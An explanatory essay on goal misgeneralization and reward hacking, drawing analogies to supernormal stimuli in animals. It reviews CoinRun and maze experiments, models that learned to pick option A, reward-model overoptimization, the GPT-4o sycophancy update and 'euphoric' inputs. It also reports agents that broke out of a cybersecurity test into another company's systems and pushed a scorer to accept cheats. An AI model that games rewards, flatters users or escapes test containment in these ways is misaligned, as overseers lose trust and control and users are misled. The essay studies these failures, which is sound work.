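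*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) argues that the risk is greatest when situations that separate the proxy from the true goal are very rare in training. It proposes training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, and offers a proof that this method holds up when those situations become more common after training. For example, an agent that runs past coins falls short on the levels where the coin has moved, so training would keep returning to those levels. This can work only if the level generator can produce such cases.

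Further training can also help without any reward information. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent went for the coin after it continued training this way in levels where the coin had been moved. A beetle trying to mate with a bottle had no comparable way to learn that the bottle was not a female.

### Two proxies in one agent

Each CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward lay ahead. Training used the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Langosco's group showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

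The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimate just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the critic had learned something like "reach the wall" and the actor something like "go right", and neither had learned "get the coin". Tinbergen had found a similar division in butterflies, whose pursuit of females and search for flowers depended on different cues, but the agent's two parts were trained on the same reward and contributed to the same behaviour.

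This makes it risky to infer an agent's goal from only one of its parts, because the actor could follow a proxy even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

### A misleading partner and a needless question

Shah's group looked for cases beyond simple games. In one, an agent in a three-dimensional world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and that order changed from game to game. During training, a partner program sometimes visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it, which was a sensible way to avoid trial and error.

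The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed it from sphere to sphere and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent could have noticed the problem, because it observed its past reward, which kept falling. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a different failure, a loss of capability.

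The partner bots in training had always been right, so following a partner had always led the agent to the right order. Mayr's goslings make the same sort of error when they accept the first moving object as a parent. The agent's error deserves extra weight because other researchers had built the agent for another purpose. Shah and colleagues admit that they designed many of their other examples to go wrong, so those examples are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice.

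Their language-model example involved no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), a prompt with ten worked examples. In each one, a computer evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6 by asking a user for the two unknown values, then giving the answer. Gopher correctly evaluated new expressions with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8, although the prompt told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. Every example included a question, so the examples fit the rule "ask at least once" as well as the rule "ask for what you don't know".

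The group's last example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Perhaps its training included mostly innocent questions, on which being informative and being harmless never conflicted. But OpenAI had told the people who judged the answers during training to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred harmful answers, in which case the fault would lie in the reward. Shah's group does not decide between these explanations. Either failure can produce the same behaviour, and only the training record can show which one did.

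Nearly all these cases involve detached cues, like the beer bottle. The end of the level has no coin, the corner has no cheese, and the partner does not know the order. The same is true of the image classifiers that Shah's group collected from earlier work, such as a skin-cancer detector that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. None of these tests offered a cue stronger than any in training, so they show only that the proxy is enough to draw the behaviour. The herring gull experiments showed more than this about green eggs.

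### Too many keys

The keys-and-chests game is the main exception. The agent moves through a maze with keys and chests and earns reward only for opening a chest, which uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and Langosco's group reversed the ratio in the test mazes.

Suppose a training maze has 5 keys and 10 chests. Each key opens a chest, so picking up another always leads to more reward. In a test maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, only the first five keys are useful. The agents nevertheless went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. They earned much less reward in the test mazes than in training, though Langosco's group shows this as a curve and does not break down where the agents lost reward.

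The agent's key collecting resembles the human appetite for sugar more than it resembles the bottle. Keys still open chests, just as sugar still provides energy, but the supply has changed. The agent never had enough keys in training, so it never learned to stop collecting them. Each key looks the same as before and only their number is unusual, so the keys aren't quite an exaggerated cue. The closest animal case is perhaps the oystercatchers that preferred five eggs to their usual three.

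In the same game, the top right corner of the screen shows the keys that the agent holds. Occasionally, an agent spent the rest of the game trying to collect these pictures of keys.

Two of Shah's agents also overdid a useful behavior. One gained reward by eating apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always around. In 200-step games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early but kept collecting shields, and so ate fewer apples. The excess was moderate, and it disappeared in agents trained on 100-step games, which had encountered situations without monsters.

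The other agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first it chopped badly, so chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it chopped well, it cleared nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. When the minimum regrowth was set to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover. Schlaepfer and colleagues warned that animal populations may likewise die out in an evolutionary trap before selection can change them. In the agent's case, its own growing skill changed the environment, without outside interference.

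### When the right answer is always A

More recent experiments apply the CoinRun design to language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 school mathematics problems converted to multiple-choice questions with four options. In one version, the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

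When tested on 135 new problems with the correct answer in random positions, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) dropped from 82 to 31 per cent correct and chose A 94 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) chose A 99 per cent of the time and got 26 per cent right, where guessing would get 25 per cent. The same model trained on shuffled answers got about 67 per cent right.

Some models could still solve the problems, and wrote out reasoning that reached the correct number, but then chose A anyway. The researchers counted these cases in two ways. They checked automatically for responses where the reasoning contained the correct number but the chosen option was wrong, and they asked another language model to judge whether the reasoning supported the correct answer. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 after training with the answer always at A and, for comparison, the judge's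 results after ordinary shuffled training.

| Parameters | Number check, always A | Judge, always A | Judge, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| 1.5 billion | 29% | 43% | 11% |
| 3 billion | 19% | 66% | 6% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| 14 billion | 2% | 5% | 3% |

The smallest model probably has few such cases because it rarely finds the right number in the first place. The two largest have few because they mostly still choose the right option despite the same ambiguous reward, so in these models the intended goal carried over to the new test. The two measures differ widely for the 3-billion model, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the middle sizes do worst on both.

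Size alone does not explain which models resisted collapse, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model mostly did not. The order of training may also have mattered. In the first stage, the models answered with only a letter, and choosing A is far easier than solving the problem without writing out the steps.

The habit of choosing A spread beyond mathematics. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the 1.5-billion Qwen model chose A 72 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 24 to 32 per cent after shuffled training. Mishra and colleagues also gave the model a choice between a harmful act and honest work. It chose the harmful act in 84 per cent of samples when that was option A and never when it was option B. This result shows a rule about position overriding whatever else the model would have responded to, but it comes from a single prompt and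 is not evidence that the model had acquired bad values.

Another 200 steps of training with shuffled answers restored some models but not others. After this training, two of the three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still chose A on about 84 per cent of the general-knowledge questions. A developer who tested only mathematics could easily miss that a model still follows the proxy on general-knowledge questions.

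### Which goal wins

When several goals fit the training, something other than the reward must determine which one the model learns. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model whose candidate goals were known in advance. They trained it to respond half the time as "Alice", who answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and half the time as "Bob", who does the reverse. The questions themselves were identical.

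If w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of the two characters, and r₁ and r₂ are the average rewards that each earns in training, then the model's expected reward is

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂.

Training raises the share of whichever character earns more reward, much as selection raises the frequency of the fitter variant. After training only on questions labelled A, the model nearly always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on those questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on the same questions labelled B. Barzdukas and colleagues present this as proof that such a failure is possible and don't claim that it resembles natural ones. They also prove that, in an idealized model, if two characters earn the same top reward, the one that starts with the larger share extends its lead, however small that lead is.

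Training history can supply such an advantage. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. The researchers tested all of them on 276 pairs of objects, many of them new, and gave each object a score for each agent. The chance of choosing A over B was then

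1 / (1 + e^(score(B) − score(A))),

so a lead of one point means that the agent picks A 73 per cent of the time. These scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of pairs that the researchers had held back. The agents' preferences among unfamiliar objects were therefore fairly consistent, although training had never asked for this.

The agents kept their goals from the first stage after the second. When the second object shared a feature with the first, they also came to value its new feature much less than they otherwise would have. This looks like blocking in animals, and Brown and Young's method for predicting the agents' preferences draws on theories of animal learning.

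Brown and Young found that shape usually counted for more than colour. Langosco's group had found the opposite with an agent trained in mazes to seek a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Both groups used networks of a kind common in image recognition, so the type of network cannot account for the difference. The particular shapes and colours may matter, since agents in Brown and Young's mazes followed a cross most and black least. Knowing that the reward was consistent with two goals would not have been enough to predict which one these agents would learn.

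*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) studies the same problem in language models, testing how training a model to follow one value changes its behaviour on others, across 66 values that developers aim for. Measurements of the model's internal activity while it applies a value predicted these side effects significantly better than written descriptions of the values.

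### Goals given in a prompt

Many current agents are language models that receive their goal as an instruction. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, told GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to find its way to a goal square in text-based grids. They then rotated, mirrored and transposed the grids, and swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on how well it navigated. An agent that had only learned to go right would have failed. The success is limited, though, because the instruction restated the goal each time and nothing had made a proxy attractive.

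When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of trials, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with a key 67 per cent of the time. Keys in games and stories usually open something, so the key is probably a detached cue that the model learned in its earlier training. The key did little harm in the simple grid, where the model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of trials.

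A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". METR, an organization that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). In Greenblatt's summary, the agents appear strongly interested in how the test scored them and put sustained effort into getting the scorer to accept cheats.

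Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on how the models learned to pursue high scores. If training had rewarded only genuine solutions, a high score would be a proxy that stopped tracking success at the task when the models found a scorer they could exploit. If tricks sometimes earned reward in training, the reward itself was faulty, as in CoastRunners.

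## Reward models pushed beyond their training data

People wrote the rule that awarded points in CoastRunners, but nobody can write a rule that scores how helpful an answer is to any question a user might ask. Developers of language models therefore train a second network, the reward model, to predict human judgments, and use its score as the reward. The judgments are the criterion and the score is the proxy. Training then pushes the language model toward text that scores well, which moves it away from the kind of text that people judged. By contrast, in the coin and cheese experiments, researchers had to move the object before anything went wrong.

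### From comparisons to a score

Judges usually see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the network until these scores predict the judges' choices under the formula that Brown and Young used for pairs of objects in their mazes. That formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction. The comparisons also set no upper limit on scores.

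Developers use a reward model's scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. In reinforcement learning, a training program uses the scores to update the model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program updates the language model using the scores and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

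A crude proxy can fail badly in this loop. *AI Finds A Way* retells how researchers rewarded a language model for positive sentiment, and the model learned to steer its text towards a wedding party whatever the prompt. Weddings are presumably among the most reliably cheerful subjects, so the score may have measured the sentiment of each text correctly, but it did not measure anything else that makes a text worth reading.

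### A model in place of the judges

Finding where a reward model fails requires knowing the true quality of answers unlike any in its training data, and paying people to judge enough of them is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

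They measured how far optimization had moved the answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y) is the probability that the original language model gives answer y, and π(y) is the probability after optimization, then

KL = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y)), and d = √KL.

If nothing has changed, d is 0. For best-of-n sampling, KL equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of 5.9 and a d of 2.4.

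The gold score under best-of-n sampling followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α is the gain per unit of distance at the start and β sets how fast the gain shrinks. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.1. It also assumes that the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d, which is a simplification. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually rise roughly in a straight line, but they could not fit them well.

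| Distance d | Answers to choose from | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 3.0 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 6.0 | 2.50 |
| 7.5 | 7 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 | 1.88 |
| 10 | 7 × 10⁴³ | 12.0 | 0 |

True quality peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. By d = 10, the chosen answers are no better than a random one, although the proxy score has doubled since the peak. Reaching d = 10 would take more answers than anyone could sample. Gao's group chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held when they checked it at n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2. The return to zero in this example lies far outside that range, but the gold score did rise and then fall in their experiments. With a worse proxy, the downturn would come sooner. If β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, a number that is easy to sample.

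Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, R(d) = d(α − β ln d), and needed a much larger distance d for the same gain, so d is not comparable between the two methods. The formula cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. When Gao's group plotted true quality against proxy score, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance. The researchers, who tested only these two sizes, had expected a more capable optimizer to exploit the proxy sooner.

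The gold model is the weak point of the design. It shares an architecture with the proxies, and Gao's group warns that reward models may resemble one another in ways that make the setting unrealistic. The gold model cannot detect any mistakes it shares with a proxy, so human judges might notice a decline in quality before the gold model's scores fall.

The effect also occurs with newer methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods when GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, judged quality. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as answer length.

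### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes.

Regressional Goodhart needs only an imperfect correlation between proxy and goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best. A reed warbler that throws out one of its own eggs instead of the cuckoo's is also misled by a noisy cue. Gao's group worked out the case where the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a higher proxy score then raises true quality and noise in proportion to their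 variances. If the variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better in true quality. True quality therefore improves less than the score does, but on average it never falls as the score rises.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves outside the range in which proxy and goal were correlated, as when an oystercatcher chooses an egg larger than any its species lays. Gao's group gives answer length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores as answers get longer. The group had seen optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Most reward models end in a linear unit, which does not limit how high the score can go. The group attributes the downturn in its curves, and most of β, to this kind of failure.

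In causal Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the proxy leaves the goal unchanged. When researchers put pointed caps on runt chickadees, the birds had taller crests but were no healthier. Answer length can fail as a proxy in the same way, because informative answers tend to be long but padding an answer does not make it more informative.

In adversarial Goodhart, another party games the proxy, as a cuckoo chick does with its rapid calls. Gao's group did not expect to see this because its language models were too weak to plan it, and warned that its curves might not hold for stronger models. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, which worked on getting their scorer to accept cheats, come much closer to adversarial Goodhart.

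An answer often involves more than one of the four kinds, so they work better as a list of questions than as categories. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether optimization does harm or merely stops helping depends partly on the tail of the proxy's error, meaning how often very large errors occur. Suppose one answer in a million has an oddity that adds 50 points to its score, while true quality varies by only a point or two. Among ten million answers, the top scorers will all be odd. If oddity is unrelated to quality, they will be average answers, and selecting them will be no better than picking at random. If odd answers tend to be bad, it will be worse.

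### How much optimization a reward model can bear

Gao's curves leave a practical question open, namely how far to optimize against a reward model trained on a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from a simple picture. Each possible answer has a true quality drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and optimization amounts to picking a good one. The expected best of n such draws is about σ√(2 ln n) above average. A limit K on the KL divergence allows a choice among roughly e^K answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any others. The gain therefore cannot exceed

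σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, the limit is a straight line in Gao's d. Once K passes the logarithm of the data, further optimization cannot help and may do harm, so the allowance for K should grow with ln(pM).

Because of the logarithm, large increases in data bring only small improvements. Aouad's group tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, raising M from 600 to 300,000. This 500-fold increase raises √(ln M) only from 2.53 to 3.55. Peak quality followed the formula closely when the labels contained no errors, with an R² (the share of variation that a formula accounts for) of 0.97 to 0.99. The fit was somewhat looser, but still held, when random noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, though, plain ln M fitted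 about as well as its square root, so the experiment is stronger evidence against fast growth than for the exact formula. The group selected among existing answers instead of training a language model, and used no human labels.

The simplest remedy is to limit how far the model drifts from its starting point, usually with a KL penalty during training. Gao's group found that the penalty worked like stopping early, because at any given distance from the starting point, true quality was no better than without it. Stopping early is still useful if the developer knows when true quality peaks, but a developer without a gold model doesn't know this.

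Another approach, pessimism, gives little credit during training to scores that the data do not support. Developers can train several reward models and use the lowest score, because models that agree on familiar text often disagree on strange text. Suppose three models give an ordinary good answer scores of 3.0, 2.8 and 3.1, and a strange answer 6.0, 1.0 and 2.5. The strange answer wins if developers use only the first model or average all three (3.17 against 2.97), but the ordinary answer wins if they use the lowest score (2.8 against 1.0). This method fails when all the models make the same mistake, which can easily happen if they were trained on the same comparisons. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

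*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds bounding the reward as an option. With a ceiling, an absurdly high score earns little more than a good one, which reduces the incentive in reinforcement learning to incur a larger KL penalty for it. But a ceiling that preserves the ranking does not change which output best-of-n sampling selects. The survey recommends combining limits on drift with changes to the reward, since an unreliable score remains unreliable under gentler optimization, and even a reshaped score will fail if optimization is unlimited.

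Finally, developers can collect new judgments on what the language model now writes and retrain the reward model. Gao's group estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round. Splitting a distance d into k rounds then adds βd ln k to the true quality. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 20, reinforcement learning against one fixed reward model yields 5.0, and four rounds yield about 12. The group expected this estimate to hold only up to some number of rounds, and retraining does not address plain noise. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes small, continual updates that use information from inside the language model during its training, and reports better robustness. This is the closest parallel to cuckoo hosts whose defences change along with the cuckoo.

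### When the judges reward the wrong thing

All these remedies assume that the judgments are correct. Gao's group noted that its design leaves out another gap, between what judges choose and what they want. In an earlier OpenAI project, a robotic hand trained on human feedback won the judges' approval by only appearing to grasp a ball.

The same gap affected ChatGPT in 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, and users found it very sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model went beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had seen that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million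 weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It described this as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the ratings are a likely but unproven contributor.

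The checks before release failed for a reason that the reward-model experiments would suggest. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users and measured their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model. These measures were closely related to the signal that the update had just added to the reward, so they were unlikely to reveal that the signal was misleading. The results were good, as were those of the automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said that it will treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the test results are good.

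The users in that trial liked the altered version, as the gulls liked the painted eggs. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI has not said how strongly users preferred that version, and nobody measured how much the flattery harmed them. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to serve people's well-being, describes such outcomes as predictable when success means whatever the user endorses at the end of a turn. It proposes measuring delayed results instead, such as regret and progress towards the user's goals. These would be a better proxy, but measuring them would be slow and expensive. The same delay kept natural selection from giving animals a way to check their progress towards having grandchildren.

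Sycophancy may also persist in a less visible form. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which offered language models choices between tasks, reports that current models tend to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, although they do not praise users effusively.

### Searching for the strongest input

Optimizing against a reward model changes the text to raise its score while the model stays fixed. Researchers can run the same kind of search on any network whose response they can measure, including one in a living animal. Baerends's group did this slowly with the gulls, choosing each dummy egg based on earlier tests.

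Carlos Ponce and colleagues automated the search in 2019. They recorded neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys while showing the animals images from a generative network, a program that turns a list of numbers into a picture. An algorithm modelled on natural selection kept the lists whose pictures made a neuron fire most, recombined and altered them, and repeated the process. The resulting pictures made neurons fire more than the natural images the researchers tried. The same year, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used an artificial network that predicted the firing of neurons in V4, an intermediate stage of the visual system, to compute images that should make chosen neurons fire as much as possible. When they showed these images to monkeys, many neurons fired above the highest rates that natural images had produced.

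These are exaggerated cues in the full sense, found without any theory of what the neurons respond to. However, they concern only single neurons or small groups, and stronger firing does not mean that the monkey likes the picture or would act on it. Bashivan's result also contrasts with Gao's, because his group optimized against a model beyond the natural range and the real response still rose. A proxy can remain good some way outside familiar conditions, but only a test on the real system shows how far.

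Text found by automated search often looks nothing like ordinary writing. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) studied machine-generated prompts that people cannot understand but that induce particular behaviour in language models. The prompts consisted mainly of punctuation and nouns that are rare in training data, and they could be distinguished from ordinary text using a small part of the model's internal activity. Such prompts seem to work by falling outside the training distribution, whereas long or flattering answers are still recognizable as answers.

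A 2026 project has searched for inputs that maximize what language models say they prefer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* presents this work by Richard Ren and colleagues. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, explains how they measured preferences. They gave a model two transcripts of conversations, laid out as though it had taken part in both, and asked which experience had made it happier. From many such choices they estimated a mean value μ and a spread s for each experience. On the usual assumptions for such a model,

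P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 2 and 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose A 76 per cent of the time. The choices were coherent enough to fit, more so in larger models. They agreed only moderately with direct ratings of happiness on a seven-point scale, with an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models.

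The researchers then optimized inputs using only forced choices between two options, and called the results "euphorics". One text, found for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, combines sunlight, a breeze, children's laughter, fresh bread, soft grass, a loved one's hand and a cup of tea. It reads like Tinbergen's rule of summation applied to contentment, with each pleasant cue adding its share. The optimized images look like noise to people, but models described them as kittens, baby pandas or a smiling woman with a baby. The inputs also raised the models' self-ratings and made their writing more positive, though they had not been optimized for either effect. In contrived comparisons, models chose the euphoric text over saving a human life.

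Artificial inputs that models prefer to anything natural appear to be supernormal stimuli, like the large green egg that gulls preferred to real ones. But the comparison is incomplete because nobody knows what the models' preference used to track. *AI Revealed Preferences* finds that models' preferences are stable but do not look like anything developers intended. Given a choice, models preferred the kind of question they pursue when left free over the questions people really ask, and several preferred abstract reflection to troubleshooting despite heavy training in coding. Without knowing what a preference used to track, one can show that an input is extreme but not that a proxy has diverged from its target.

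Williams doubts that the measurements concern pleasure. A model's choice could equally reflect its judgment of which conversation was better, or its learned role as a helpful assistant. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, also raises the possibility of role-play in the Fortune article *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026). The objection is strong against claims about how the models feel, but it matters less here because the comparison is with Tinbergen's experiments, which did not depend on what the gulls felt about wooden eggs.

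According to Gioino, models that could choose repeatedly among several options came to pick the euphoric input most of the time. Their scores on standard tests of ability did not suffer. But models that had been exposed to euphorics became more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse if researchers promised them more euphorics, which is the closest this work comes to measuring a harm.

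## Arguments over whether evolution predicts how trained AI will behave

Researchers, not the language models, ran the search that found the "euphoric" inputs. Some writers on AI risk expect more capable systems to find or build such inputs for themselves, as people invented sweets. They argue this partly from human evolution.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of the comparison in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007), an essay about consumer goods that borrows the vocabulary of machine learning. A candy bar contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything hunter-gatherers ate, and Yudkowsky describes it as a point that "wasn't in the training dataset". In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues applied the idea to AI. They used the word "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and they gave humans as an example,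 since natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who pursue their own goals.

The fullest statement of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* presents the relevant chapter as an answer to the natural hope that developers who keep selecting friendly AI systems will end up with friendly ones. The book's examples include ice cream, which is an exaggerated cue, as well as sucralose (a sweetener that gives the body almost no energy) and sex with contraception, which are both detached cues.

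### The premises and the conclusion

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, which rejects the argument, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Evolution's "goal" is animals that copy their genes as much as possible.
2. Humans do not want to copy their genes as much as possible.
3. Developers want AI systems to pursue some goal, and they develop them in much the way that evolution developed humans.
4. Therefore AI systems will not share the developers' goal.

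The premises support only a weaker conclusion, that a trained system need not share the goal, and one case is enough to establish that. Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger claim. In passages that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), they call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict" and extremely unlikely to match ours. That claim requires knowing how often such processes go wrong, and *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* points out that human evolution is the only case we have of a process that created general intelligence.

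Human evolution is a single case, so it is weak evidence about how often such processes fail. Someone who initially treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely would, after one failure in one trial, raise the expected rate from one half to two thirds. Even this increase assumes that human evolution and AI training are two draws from the same pool, which most critics deny.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use ice cream to argue that nobody could foresee the details. Aliens who had studied human evolution might expect people to crave something fatty, sweet and salty, but bear fat with honey and salt flakes would fit that description at least as well as ice cream. The example seems weaker than they think, because ice cream has much the same mixture of fat and sugar as milk, and aliens who paid attention to babies could have come close. They would probably still have missed that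 people like it frozen. Someone who knows the selection pressure may therefore predict the kind of thing that will appeal but get the details wrong. Whether that is good enough for AI depends on how much harm the details can do.

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks makes a different argument from evolution. He argues that AI systems will undergo natural selection, which would give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich question how far natural selection can explain advanced AI. In *The Selfish Machine*, a 2025 summary of the paper, Boudry asks why an AI not produced by natural selection would want to dominate anyone. That is a fair question for Hendrycks, but it does not apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who do not expect AI to inherit animal drives. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to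 their book, they trace friendship to our ancestors' need for allies in a tribe, and conclude that human ideals depend on a history no AI shares.

### Whether fitness was ever a target

Some critics deny that evolution optimized humans for fitness. They say that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and that the favoured traits keep changing.

They illustrate this with a breeder who likes pale moths. Suppose one gene controls colour and comes in a light and a dark version. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two light copies, 48 carry one of each and 16 carry two dark copies. The breeder lets all 36 of the lightest moths breed, along with 36 of the mixed ones and 8 of the dark ones. If each passes on 100 copies of the gene, the 120 light copies become 5,400 and the 80 dark copies become 2,600. Fitness, the number of copies passed on per original copy, is therefore 45 for the light version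 and 32.5 for the dark. The breeder wanted pale moths, and the fitness figures measure how much she favoured them, so it would be odd to say that she was optimizing for fitness.

Selection follows the same arithmetic when birds do the choosing, but the traits it favors can change. In England, birds once ate the dark peppered moths and left the light ones. When soot blackened the towns, the dark moths had the advantage, until the air became cleaner and the light ones returned. Some bacteria go through a longer cycle. A strain that makes a toxin and its antidote kills its rivals, but once every survivor is immune, making the toxin wastes energy. After the toxin disappears, making the antidote wastes energy too, and once the antidote is also gone, the pair becomes useful again. Developers who train a network to classify pictures do not reverse their criterion in this way, so the critics say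 a trained AI should stay closer to its target than humans stayed to fitness.

Defenders of the analogy reply that the breeder chose a fixed colour and made survival depend on it, whereas in the wild the favoured colour depended on what helped moths survive and reproduce. Reproduction was therefore the constant. They add that AI training also has shifting targets. A program that learns the board game Go by playing other programs can benefit from a trick until its opponents learn to counter it, but the criterion is always winning. The critics answer that winning looks the same in every game, while the bacteria benefit from opposite traits at different times.

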